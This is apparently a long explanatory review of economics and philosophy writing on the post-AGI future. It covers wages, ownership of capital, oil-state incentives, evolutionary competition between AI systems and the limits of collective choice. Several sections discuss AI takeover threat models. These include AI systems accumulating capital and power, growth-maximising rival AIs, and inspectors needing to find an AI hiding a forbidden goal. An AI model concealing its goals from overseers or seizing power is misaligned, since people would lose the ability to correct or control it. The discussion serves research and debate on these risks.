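Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of computing produces $5,000 of output a year and that replacing a worker takes 10 units. No employer will pay that worker more than $50,000 a year, because computing can do the job for that amount. If people and AI do the same work side by side, competition between employers also keeps the wage from falling below $50,000. The table shows an economy with 100 such workers as its supply of computing grows.

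| Units of computing | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | $55 million | $50,000 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | $505 million | $50,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $5.005 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Nobody's pay falls, but a strike that would once have cut output by a quarter eventually has almost no effect on it. "We Won't Be Missed", the title of Restrepo's paper, refers to this change. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI world it would carry on almost unchanged.

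Better software wouldn't necessarily lower wages. If AI became ten times more efficient at every kind of work, replacing a worker would take a tenth as much computing, but each unit of computing would also produce ten times as much. Workers would lose out if AI improved mainly at their kind of job.

Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much if they stay. Individuals could still lose a lot. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by software, pay in a trade can drop suddenly when AI masters the trade's last remaining task.

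The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But people who own no land may not benefit from that combined rise.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses comparative advantage to support the optimistic view of wages. Even if robots do everything better than people, their advantage will be larger at some tasks than at others, so both sides can gain from trade. Italians, for example, earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people in it. But the paper's author also thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance if other scarce inputs came to limit production.

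Restrepo's paper says that much of today's work may stay with people because growth doesn't depend on it. Fortune (2026) presented the paper less tentatively, as an argument that AI won't take over most human work. Jobs that people keep for this reason might be pleasant and secure, but people can't gain much bargaining power by withholding work that the economy can do without.

### Who would own the machines

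If most income goes to the owners of computers and robots, people could keep their influence by owning them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel revive Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra machines needed workers to run them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

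The richest 10% of American households already hold 93% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Many poorer families have most of their savings in a house, which would contribute little to a robot economy. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to go eventually to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save most and invest for long-run growth. If two equal fortunes grow at 10% and 8% a year, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century and about 93 million times as large after a thousand years. Very few people might then control the long-run future, through inherited wealth.

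Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income could fall to zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing forever. Capital would keep growing only if new machines always earned more than the value they lose plus the return savers demand. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. If savers want another 3%, new machines must earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise the stock of machines would stop growing, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

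Workers would still have some power in that world. In an economy like the one in the table, with labour's share at 20% to 30%, losing half the workers would reduce output by 10% to 15%. Restrepo doesn't rule this out, because he assumes endless growth in computing without explaining who would keep paying for it. But the improvements that make old machines obsolete also make new ones more productive, and Albrecht accepts that it is unclear which effect would be larger.

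Trammell and Patel want a global, highly progressive tax on capital. They admit that it would slow growth and that countries would be tempted to undercut one another. Albrecht thinks it would also lower wages, because savers who don't get the return they want after tax will spend their money instead of investing it, leaving workers with fewer machines. This objection matters most during the transition, while people still live on wages. Once they live on redistributed income, slower growth still matters because it leaves less to redistribute.

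Governments could also tax consumption or land, as the economist Basil Halperin has suggested. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, similar to deciding how many fish to catch while leaving enough to breed. The best rate depends on how much people discount the future. These proposals differ in cost, but all need a government willing and able to collect the tax.

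AI systems might also end up owning the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who writes as one of the team behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the human share to fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know better than people which to buy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. The comparison shows that old fortunes can lose their influence, but it doesn't show that AI systems will acquire them, because the aristocrats lost out to other people.

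### The comparison with oil states

A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put powerful governments and companies in a similar position. If their income came from AI, they would get no return on paying for schools or supporting the unemployed, and would stop doing so. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the same series, stresses that besides the danger of inequality, social change of any kind becomes harder if society has less reason to care about people while existing powers become more entrenched.

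The comparison with oil understates the danger in one way. The rulers of an oil state still need loyal people to serve in the army its oil pays for, but rulers with AI might not. An AI might also have goals of its own, unlike oil, and the rulers who hoped to profit from it could lose control themselves. Drago and Laine's argument is about the incentives of whoever holds power, and those incentives would be different if the AI held it.

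In other ways, the comparison with oil states is too bleak. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. But Norway is a much easier test, because most Norwegians still work. Generosity would also cost very little. In the last row of the table, giving all 100 workers another $50,000 a year would take about 0.1% of output. Even rulers who cared only slightly about people might pay that much, though they could do so without giving anyone a say in how they ruled.

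### Influence without labour

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what is valued. A retired investor may do no work, yet her wishes direct the work of others. A baby neither works nor directs anyone, but its parents work for its benefit. Restrepo's model is about who does the labour, so even if it is entirely correct, people could still decide what the AI systems build.

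People could also lose their influence and still be valued. 80,000 Hours describes a possible near-utopia in which people are happy but benevolent AI systems fundamentally control society.

Much of the optimism about human influence therefore rests on people directing work they don't do. They could own shares, vote for governments that regulate AI, or each have an AI delegate, a system that argues and negotiates for them. Kulveit and colleagues include delegates among their proposals because a delegate could keep up with negotiations too fast or complicated for a person. Delegates would be useful only if developers could make them faithful, which is again the problem of training AI goals. Richer people might also be able to afford better delegates. Even a faithful delegate would carry out whatever its owner wanted, including wants that AI-made media had instilled. A separate danger is that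 some of the delegates' rivals might have values that make it easier for them to compete.

### What would keep property and law in force

Shares and votes have value only while courts, police and armies uphold them. Zvi notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume a world that goes on supporting human life. When they predict who will inherit property, they similarly assume that property rights will still be upheld. People who might lose their property or vote can now strike, refuse orders or revolt, but AI would weaken all three options at about the same time.

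Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive anyway. People whose work nobody needs might still have power because they can do damage, and AI may spread that ability more widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. The commenter from the *Gradual Disempowerment* team finds this unconvincing, because a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on data centres, and a government that feared such attacks would have a reason to keep its human population small and under control. This reply seems strong, and such threats would also frighten other citizens into accepting surveillance that made resistance impossible.

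AI systems might respect human property because they want secure property rights for their own dealings, and taking from people could make their own claims look insecure. This reasoning might protect people if no clear line separated human owners from AI owners. But societies have often protected one group's property while taking another's, and the difference between people and AI systems would be easy to see.

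The more dependable protection would be AI systems whose training led them to obey the law even when nobody could force them to. Carlsmith's hope for AI with safe motives would then have to cover the systems that run police forces, courts and armies, and whatever laws they were trained to uphold. A legal right to vote would still protect people if the automated police refused to help a president cancel an election, but not if they were loyal to the president personally.

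People have more leverage to secure such protections while governments and companies still need their work. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and distributing its returns broadly. Workers in the last row of the table could not demand this by threatening to shut down the economy, so they would have to rely on goodwill.

### How far the data are from the limit

Current economies are nowhere near the limit in these models, where labour's share of income is zero. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in US business outside farming recently rose to as much as 44%, which leaves labour about 56%. Falling employment in particular jobs wouldn't show that the limit was close, because older labour-saving machines had that effect too. Restrepo's figures for computing also suggest that the limit is far off. He uses a 2023 estimate to put the world's computing capacity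 at about 10²¹ operations per second, and he puts a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to close that gap. Fewer doublings might be enough to replace workers, because an AI doesn't have to match everything a brain does to replace a worker.

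## Whether competition produces a future that nobody chose

Even if people kept their property and votes, and every AI system faithfully served its owner, competition between the owners could produce a future none of them wanted. A company that spent some of its computing on things people enjoy would grow more slowly than one that put all of it into growth. AI systems without owners would face the same pressure. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considers what this pressure might eventually eliminate, and argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control it.

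### What evolution could remove

Evolution has produced minds, language and friendship, but Bostrom thinks this history is weak evidence that it will go on producing good things. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the others. And if progress so far was inevitable, it could still stop once consciousness or enjoyment no longer helped anyone to survive and reproduce.

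One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. An upload could rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping its own ability to add up. Later it might rent modules for language, and even for decisions about its personal life. An upload that insisted on doing all this itself would be less efficient than its rivals, and they would gradually take its place. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody was conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because there would be no one, human or machine, who could benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans.

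In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. They spend all their time on repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help future minds do the same.

Animals and people also do many otherwise useless things to show off, and future minds might do the same. A peacock's tail is convincing evidence of health because an unhealthy peacock couldn't grow and carry one. Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve much of value. Banks already judge borrowers by their financial statements rather than their expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display unnecessary. Some display is also wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth.

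This kind of pressure is weak today because most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and because children take years to grow up. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom suggests that an upload population might double within days. Even expanding into space at the speed of light wouldn't provide enough resources for long. Between years 100 and 200 of such an expansion, the volume within reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to keep running.

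Minds that enjoy life might die out, or they might remain as numerous as before while their share of the world's resources shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would use up nearly all the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

### Why Bostrom looks to a singleton

People could try to prevent anyone from creating ruthlessly competitive minds. Error-correcting codes would stop random mutations, but learning and new combinations of modules could still change a mind's character in unexpected ways. Some people alive today would also willingly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which ways of life are profitable. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their full range of abilities and interests. The economy would still use outsourcing where it was most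 productive.

A government might need to step in to protect art and conversation, even though people who value them can spend their own money on them. Bostrom argues that more efficient agents might take that money, by force or by lobbying for unfair laws. Values could also drift over the generations. The survival of worthwhile lives into the distant future is also a public good, so each person has a reason to let others pay for it.

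A single country couldn't keep up such a policy for long. The taxes and subsidies would make it less productive than its rivals, which would eventually overtake it. Its leaders might drop the policy well before then if they saw this coming. A singleton wouldn't have this problem because it would have no rivals.

Bostrom considers whether worthwhile lives could instead survive a general war over resources. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and some of those who enjoy life would probably choose the winning side. But an alliance that won and enforced its laws everywhere would itself be a singleton, and war is a dangerous way to create one.

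Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world state, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement, so a singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship or even a government. It might interfere very little in daily life. He claims only that we have no strong reason to be confident about whether evolution will go well or badly by default. His argument for a singleton applies only if evolution would go badly by default and if caring about something besides growth puts minds at a disadvantage while they are competing.

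### How farming spread

The spread of farming shows that competition can transform human life without anyone choosing the result. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses it as the main historical example of how competition could lead to an evolutionary future. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because humanity never made the decision.

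In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive in which early farmers explain their choices. His account of the shift to farming is a plausible reading of the evidence about population and health. Even if farming turned out to be better for people, the shift would still show that such an important change could happen without a collective choice.

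Whether a future counts as chosen depends on what people wanted before competition began. A future that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand is still an evolutionary one, even if digital minds evolve to love their work so much that they are glad of the result. The term doesn't cover a compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied, or competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections and many markets.

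Farming didn't remove everything people valued, since farmers still loved their children and told jokes. The example is therefore much better evidence that competition can override choice than it is for Bostrom's bleakest scenarios.

### Why the pressure could return

Many modern customs survive without giving anyone a competitive advantage. Assadi suggests that countries which restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels are making themselves poorer and sicker, yet such restrictions are common. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time", because economic growth has outpaced population growth and left people unusually free to act on beliefs and wishes that don't help them survive. For example, a well-paid office worker can be wrong about almost anything outside her job and still live comfortably, whereas a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are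 may go hungry.

Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. First, physical limits probably constrain how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, so output from a fixed stock of resources should eventually grow more slowly. If population kept growing, income per person would fall. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a custom may become irrelevant before its disadvantages eliminate it. If progress slowed, selection would have much longer to act on whatever practices remained.

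The argument is weaker for humans than for digital minds. People might keep choosing small families, and Assadi considers it an open question whether groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, will eventually dominate the population. Digital minds could multiply without any broad change in what people want, because only a few of them would have to start copying themselves.

### World government, coordination and defence

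Assadi thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future, though none is certain to.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. Countries might agree to create one, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration raising a country's share from 15% to 95%. The same gain relative to the rest of the world would raise it to about 76%, which might still be enough to conquer the others. But several countries could speed up together, leaving none dominant. A world government would also have to last, and one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth will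 support life.

Independent powers might instead restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. They moved one spot each day so everyone had a turn at the best places, and they enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

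Agreements between rivals are harder when carrying them out changes the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The first country might then use the strength it gains from its share to demand more. Jon Hovi and other researchers have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums, which they would lose if they cheated. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that both sides jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust the robots. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code looked legitimate to expert readers but contained a hidden cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country pretend to disarm.

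AI systems might be able to make binding promises more easily if they could show one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because the workings of a large neural network may be as hard for the system itself to understand as our brains are for us. He thinks it is too early to say whether future technology will help honesty more than deception.

If defence were much easier than attack, people wouldn't need a world government or an agreement to stop competition from deciding their future. A community that could easily hold its territory could live as it liked, even if its way of life made it less productive. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this protection until farmers had ships that could reach them. In space, distance might one day protect communities in the same way. But strong defences would protect only the communities that still existed, and still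 had values worth protecting, when those defences became possible.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns these conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. It is only a lower bound because a world government, for example, might exist and still do nothing to stop the process. Assadi doesn't propose specific values, so those below are illustrations. The last column is multiplied by 0.9 to allow for a 10% chance that humans die out or AI takes over first.

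| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound | With a 10% chance of earlier extinction or AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The adjustment makes an evolutionary future less likely, but it doesn't make human choice more likely. In the first row, the chance of an evolutionary future falls from at least 21% to at least 18.9%, while the chance that humans don't choose the future, for any of these reasons, rises to at least 28.9%. Competition might also continue after an AI takeover if many rival AI systems took over together.

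Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. This is true, but that confidence is easier to reach than it sounds. In the last row, each condition has an 80% chance of holding even if the earlier ones have failed, and the bound is below 1%. But the failures may have a common cause. If deception became much easier than detection, countries might fail both to form a world government and to reach agreements, so anyone who learned of the first failure should expect the second. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would wrongly treat them as independent.

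### Compete now, enjoy it later

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano dispute the assumption that minds with values besides growth must devote resources to those values while they compete. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people can spend the early years gathering resources as ruthlessly as anyone else, and pursue that goal once the competition is over. Competition would then affect what everyone does for a while, but not necessarily whose values shape the long-run future.

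Shulman's example is a race to settle space between a civilisation that wants to create happy lives and one that cares only about expanding. Both would send out probes that build copies of themselves at each new star. The first civilisation's probes would also have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. These would add very little to the information a probe needs anyway, and Shulman suggests that they might slow it down by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the slower probes would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the rival's, which would matter far less than accidents along the way.

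Even that difference would eventually decide the race if space had no limits, but the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies forever out of reach, so the race has to end. Computers can also check copies for errors, which would make the instructions much less likely to mutate than genes.

Christiano argues more generally that AI systems might be able to plan over millions of years and make successors who share their goals, and that selection would then favour patience, whatever the patient minds cared about. Animals, by contrast, mostly follow short-term drives and don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution has favoured drives that happen to spread their genes. A person who wants to help others usually helps them now, while someone who wants power pursues it and so ends up with more of it. Parents also can't pass on their values exactly.

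Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds it plausible that some altruism would survive because altruists plan for the distant future, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and armies can plan ahead too, and rich people will invest in AI and try to influence its goals. A selfish person who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason as any altruist to care about the distant future, so selection for patience would not specifically favor kindness. Much of today's kindness is impulsive, and it might disappear even if strategic kindness survived.

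The underlying idea is what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof in game theory. In games such as noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof depends on the players having the same moves and on an extra move doing no harm. Neither condition is guaranteed in competition over the future, which is why the idea is an assumption.

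If it holds, agents who start with 30% of the resources can expect to end up with roughly 30%. Human choices about which goals to give AI systems, and how to divide power between them, could then matter for as long as the race lasted. Even a patient civilisation still needs one of Assadi's conditions, because if it never became safe from its rivals, it could never stop competing and enjoy what it had won.

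### Rivals who value growth for its own sake

Joe Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems that competition can cause. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries might, for example, build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather spend the money elsewhere. Settlers racing through space might burn whole star systems to travel slightly faster, though all of them would prefer a slower race that left more to enjoy. Since everyone would gain from an agreement, Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making and checking promises could prevent many such losses.

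The other problem is a rival that values expansion for its own sake, which Carlsmith compares to a swarm of locusts. An AI that wanted paperclips would eventually have to stop burning galaxies so that it had material for paperclips, so it might accept a deal to slow down. The locust-like AI would have no interest in the deal, and if it also enjoyed building weapons, it wouldn't agree to disarm. Agents with other values could copy its strategy only by destroying what they wanted to keep.

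How much this matters depends on how much advantage a rival would gain by burning resources. If it made the rival 1% faster, its lead after ten billion light years would be 100 million light years, compared with the hundredth of a light year in Shulman's example. Shulman points out that the patient civilisation would also burn resources early on, when that helped it reach many more galaxies. The two strategies would differ most near the end of the race, when few galaxies were left to reach. The size of the loss depends on the physics of space travel and on how many resources a civilisation would need to defend a galaxy it had reached, and nobody knows enough about either to give a reliable figure.

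Rivals can have an advantage even if they don't value growth. Carlsmith notes that an agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy one that does both. The most effective strategy might require cruelty or tyranny, which good agents would regard as bad in themselves. Good agents might also have to protect frail humans when their rivals don't. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip the work of making sure they share its goals, and one that never checks whether it is making a mistake can move faster. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

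Current AI training could create a similar imbalance, because it works best for goals that people can measure. People might also hand their resources to a badly designed AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time. In both cases, some values would gain influence because of the tools and mistakes of one period, even if competition did not generally favour them.

Carlsmith concedes that it is easy to find a rival that breaks the strategy-stealing assumption when he can choose from all possible value systems. Such a rival might never exist. But once many kinds of AI system are competing, slightly stronger preferences for growth could accumulate even if nobody deliberately creates an AI that wants only growth. The assumption therefore gives a good reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything people value, but not enough reason to ignore the possibility.

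### The danger of preventing competition

If no agreement can satisfy a rival, the remaining options are to prevent anyone from creating it or to stop it from growing. That could mean banning some kinds of AI, or limiting reproduction, military power and settlement in space. Somebody would have to enforce these rules everywhere for as long as the danger lasted.

Such an enforcer could itself do terrible harm. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be much more stable than those of the past. Its rulers would have no freer countries to compare themselves with and no rivals to keep up with, so they could let science and the economy stagnate. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent. Carlsmith adds that people who call for more central control tend to picture the version they would like best, but may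 well get a different one.

The choice may be less stark if only a few kinds of rival are dangerous. A narrow ban on creating AI systems that value growth for its own sake would leave most ways of life alone. Bostrom's singleton could likewise allow experiments and step in only when one threatened its constitution. But inspectors enforcing even a narrow ban would need to recognise a forbidden goal inside an AI that had a strong reason to hide it, and they might have to search very widely to find such an AI.

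Assadi also doubts how much anyone could achieve. He measures the tractability of the problem by how much a reasonable effort would reduce the probability of a bad evolutionary outcome, compared with doing nothing. Those who worry most about this outcome tend to think that competition has shaped history more than decisions have, so they should expect the reduction to be small. The argument is a good reason for modesty, though it relies on a past in which nobody had the technology to coordinate across the world.

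### When competition produces values people recognise

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the pessimists have misunderstood where human values come from, and that competition created much of what Bostrom fears it would remove. He argues that kindness, love and a sense of fairness evolved as our ancestors competed fiercely for survival, because groups whose members cooperated did better than those whose members fought one another. In his account, anger helped people punish cheats, and curiosity helped them find new ways of living.

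Competition doesn't have to make everyone alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain extremely varied. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to a coalition that forms to stop any one power from taking over. This variety is evidence against a uniform future, but plankton presumably value nothing, so they provide little evidence about whether a varied future would be good.

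Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only when agents can gain from working together and have roughly equal power, so that a group can restrain any one member. The agents also have to communicate, remember who cheated and expect to meet again, and their ability to calculate must be limited. A person follows a rule such as "don't steal" partly because she can't work out the consequences of every possible theft. An AI that could do so might cooperate whenever cooperating benefited it and have no use for the rule.

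AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people. They could communicate faster, remember for longer and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts. They might also merge into larger minds, which would have to offer each new member values it could accept. But if a few systems became far stronger than the rest, or if they could calculate well enough not to need rules, the process that produced human kindness might not happen again.

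Equality of power is the condition that matters most for people. Even if AI systems developed friendship and fairness among themselves, humans could be much too weak to be included. Tomasik similarly expects cooperation between powerful agents to continue because it helps them succeed, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will. Human societies have become very good at cooperation while keeping billions of animals in factory farms. Millidge's argument is therefore a reason to think a future without any recognisable values is less likely, but it offers people much less reassurance about their own place in the future.

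Carlsmith raises a related possibility, that competition might not produce Bostrom's unconscious society. Even agents that cared only about growth would have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit their rivals. If any mind that understands itself and the world is also conscious, competition couldn't remove consciousness without making the mind less capable. Nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to know whether every such mind is conscious, and conscious minds might still suffer.

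### Whether people ever controlled their descendants

Hanson is more accepting of competition. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that people are free to pursue their current values instead of trying to win the evolutionary game, but they must then accept that behaviour like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. Someone who builds a useful bridge may help civilisation as a whole and still be outcompeted by those who put the same effort into reproduction.

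People who fear losing control of the future may never have had it. Hunter-gatherers didn't control their farming descendants, and medieval farmers would probably find much of modern life shocking. Tomasik observes that human values have drifted considerably even where evolutionary pressure was weak. Later generations often call such changes moral progress, though their ancestors might not have agreed.

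This is largely right about the past, and it counts against treating any departure from present values as a disaster. It is a weaker guide to what AI will do. Every earlier generation inherited human bodies and brains, which limited how far its values could drift, and parents had some influence over their children, though not control. AI systems needn't inherit any of this. Their values might drift much further than those of any human generation, or hardly at all if they copy their goals exactly. In the second case, the people who trained the first such systems would have more control over their successors than any earlier generation had.

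## Whether humanity can act as a "we" that steers

A world government or a binding treaty might keep competition from deciding the future, but somebody would have to set it up. Writers on AI often say that "we" should do it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that we "must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". This "we" seems to mean humanity, but in the previous sentence "we" means OpenAI, which thinks it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI can decide what to build next, but it is much less clear that humanity can decide anything as a group.

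### Four meanings of "we"

The "we" in "we must decide what AI is for" could mean each person separately, as in "we should all eat less salt", which is advice anyone can follow alone. It could mean people who coordinate, like neighbours who each agree not to water their lawns during a drought on the understanding that the others will do the same. It could mean an institution that acts for everybody, as when a citizen says "we declared war" although only parliament voted. Or it could be a figure of speech, as in "we domesticated the dog", which sums up what many people did over thousands of years without any of them planning it.

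One person can decide whether to use a chatbot, but not what AI is for. People who coordinate need some way to know that the others are keeping their word, and an institution needs the authority to enforce its decisions. If "we" is only a figure of speech, nobody can follow advice about what "we" should do. A sentence about "we" can cause confusion when it is true in one sense but useful only in another. For example, "We can still choose to stop" is true in the sense that AI development would stop if every developer stopped, but it doesn't follow that anyone can make them all stop.

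### Ball's case against the collective "we"

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On Technological Destiny* (2024) that no "we" decides where technology goes. He quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission: "We are the decisionmakers". Her agency could decide some things, such as whether to sue a company, but Ball objects to the idea that anybody chooses the course of technology as a whole. Humanity has no single mind, and people have nowhere to vote on whether AI should transform the world. He thinks English encourages the mistake because its sentences need a subject, so people supply one.

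He also doubts that a decision-maker could have seen far enough ahead to anticipate electricity's effects. Many homes had dark red or green walls, partly to hide the soot from kerosene lamps, until electric light made white walls practical. Electricity also meant that factory owners no longer had to put the machines that used the most power next to a steam engine. That helped make the assembly line possible, which changed the skills manufacturers needed for decades.

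Ball shares the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's suspicion of people who want to give society a single direction, because they tend to turn a private dream into a compulsory way of life. He would rather have the state act as an umpire between people with different dreams. He expects world government to remain neither feasible nor desirable, however intelligent AI becomes. But he is encouraged that nobody can set a destination, because he thinks this lets individual efforts change the direction. He says individuals are more powerful than a collective "we", which he thinks doesn't exist.

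That conclusion doesn't follow. An individual can have more power than a "we" that doesn't exist and still have almost none. For example, nobody decides how long a traffic jam lasts, and no single driver can shorten it. The case of electricity counts against individuals as much as against governments. The families who bought the first electric lamps changed the future, but they didn't steer it, because they didn't foresee white walls any better than a regulator would have.

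How much one participant's effort matters depends on whether everyone must act or one person is enough. Suppose that ten companies could each build a dangerous AI, and that the harm happens if even one of them does. One company's restraint makes a difference only if the other nine also hold back. If each of them independently has a 50% chance of doing so, an invented figure, all nine hold back about 0.2% of the time. An agreement that raised each company's chance to 95% would raise that figure to about 63%, giving each company far more influence. A security patch, however, needs only one person to write it, and then everyone can use it. If each of nine other programmers has a 10% chance of writing the patch, there is a 39% chance that none of them will and that the tenth programmer's work will matter.

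Ball advises building tools, developing ideas and persuading others, and his argument is more convincing for work like this. In the same post he recommends reading about xz, a widely used compression program. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins to his computer were taking about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in xz. No authority had asked him to look, but his discovery did so much good because the people who maintain versions of Linux were organised enough to withdraw the affected software quickly.

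Ball argues convincingly against treating humanity as a single decision-maker, but smaller groups might still coordinate, and he ends his essay hoping that people will bring about a better future together. He has since become head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) considers how people can keep control of their institutions as AI improves, which is a more modest aim than choosing a course for humanity.

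### What makes a group an agent

Some groups make decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit treat a group as an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. A company can do this by estimating demand, aiming for profit and building a factory accordingly, and it can carry on after all its original staff have left. A crowd leaving a stadium isn't an agent, even though everyone in it is heading for the exits. Humanity is more like the crowd, since it has no settled way to form a view about whether an AI system is dangerous, or to act on that view.

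Giving everyone a vote wouldn't be enough to change that. Suppose three equally large blocs of countries agree to stop an AI project if and only if the AI is dangerous and safeguards are missing.

| | Is this AI dangerous? | Are safeguards missing? | Should the project stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

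Each bloc is consistent. Bloc B thinks the safeguards are good enough, and Bloc C thinks the AI doesn't need any. But as a group they accept both reasons for stopping and still refuse to stop. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it isn't especially rare. If each bloc answered the first two questions by tossing coins, the group would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. As the number of voters grows, the chance approaches 25%.

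List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule removes the problem entirely, because none can accept every combination of views that members might consistently hold, give all members equal weight, handle every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

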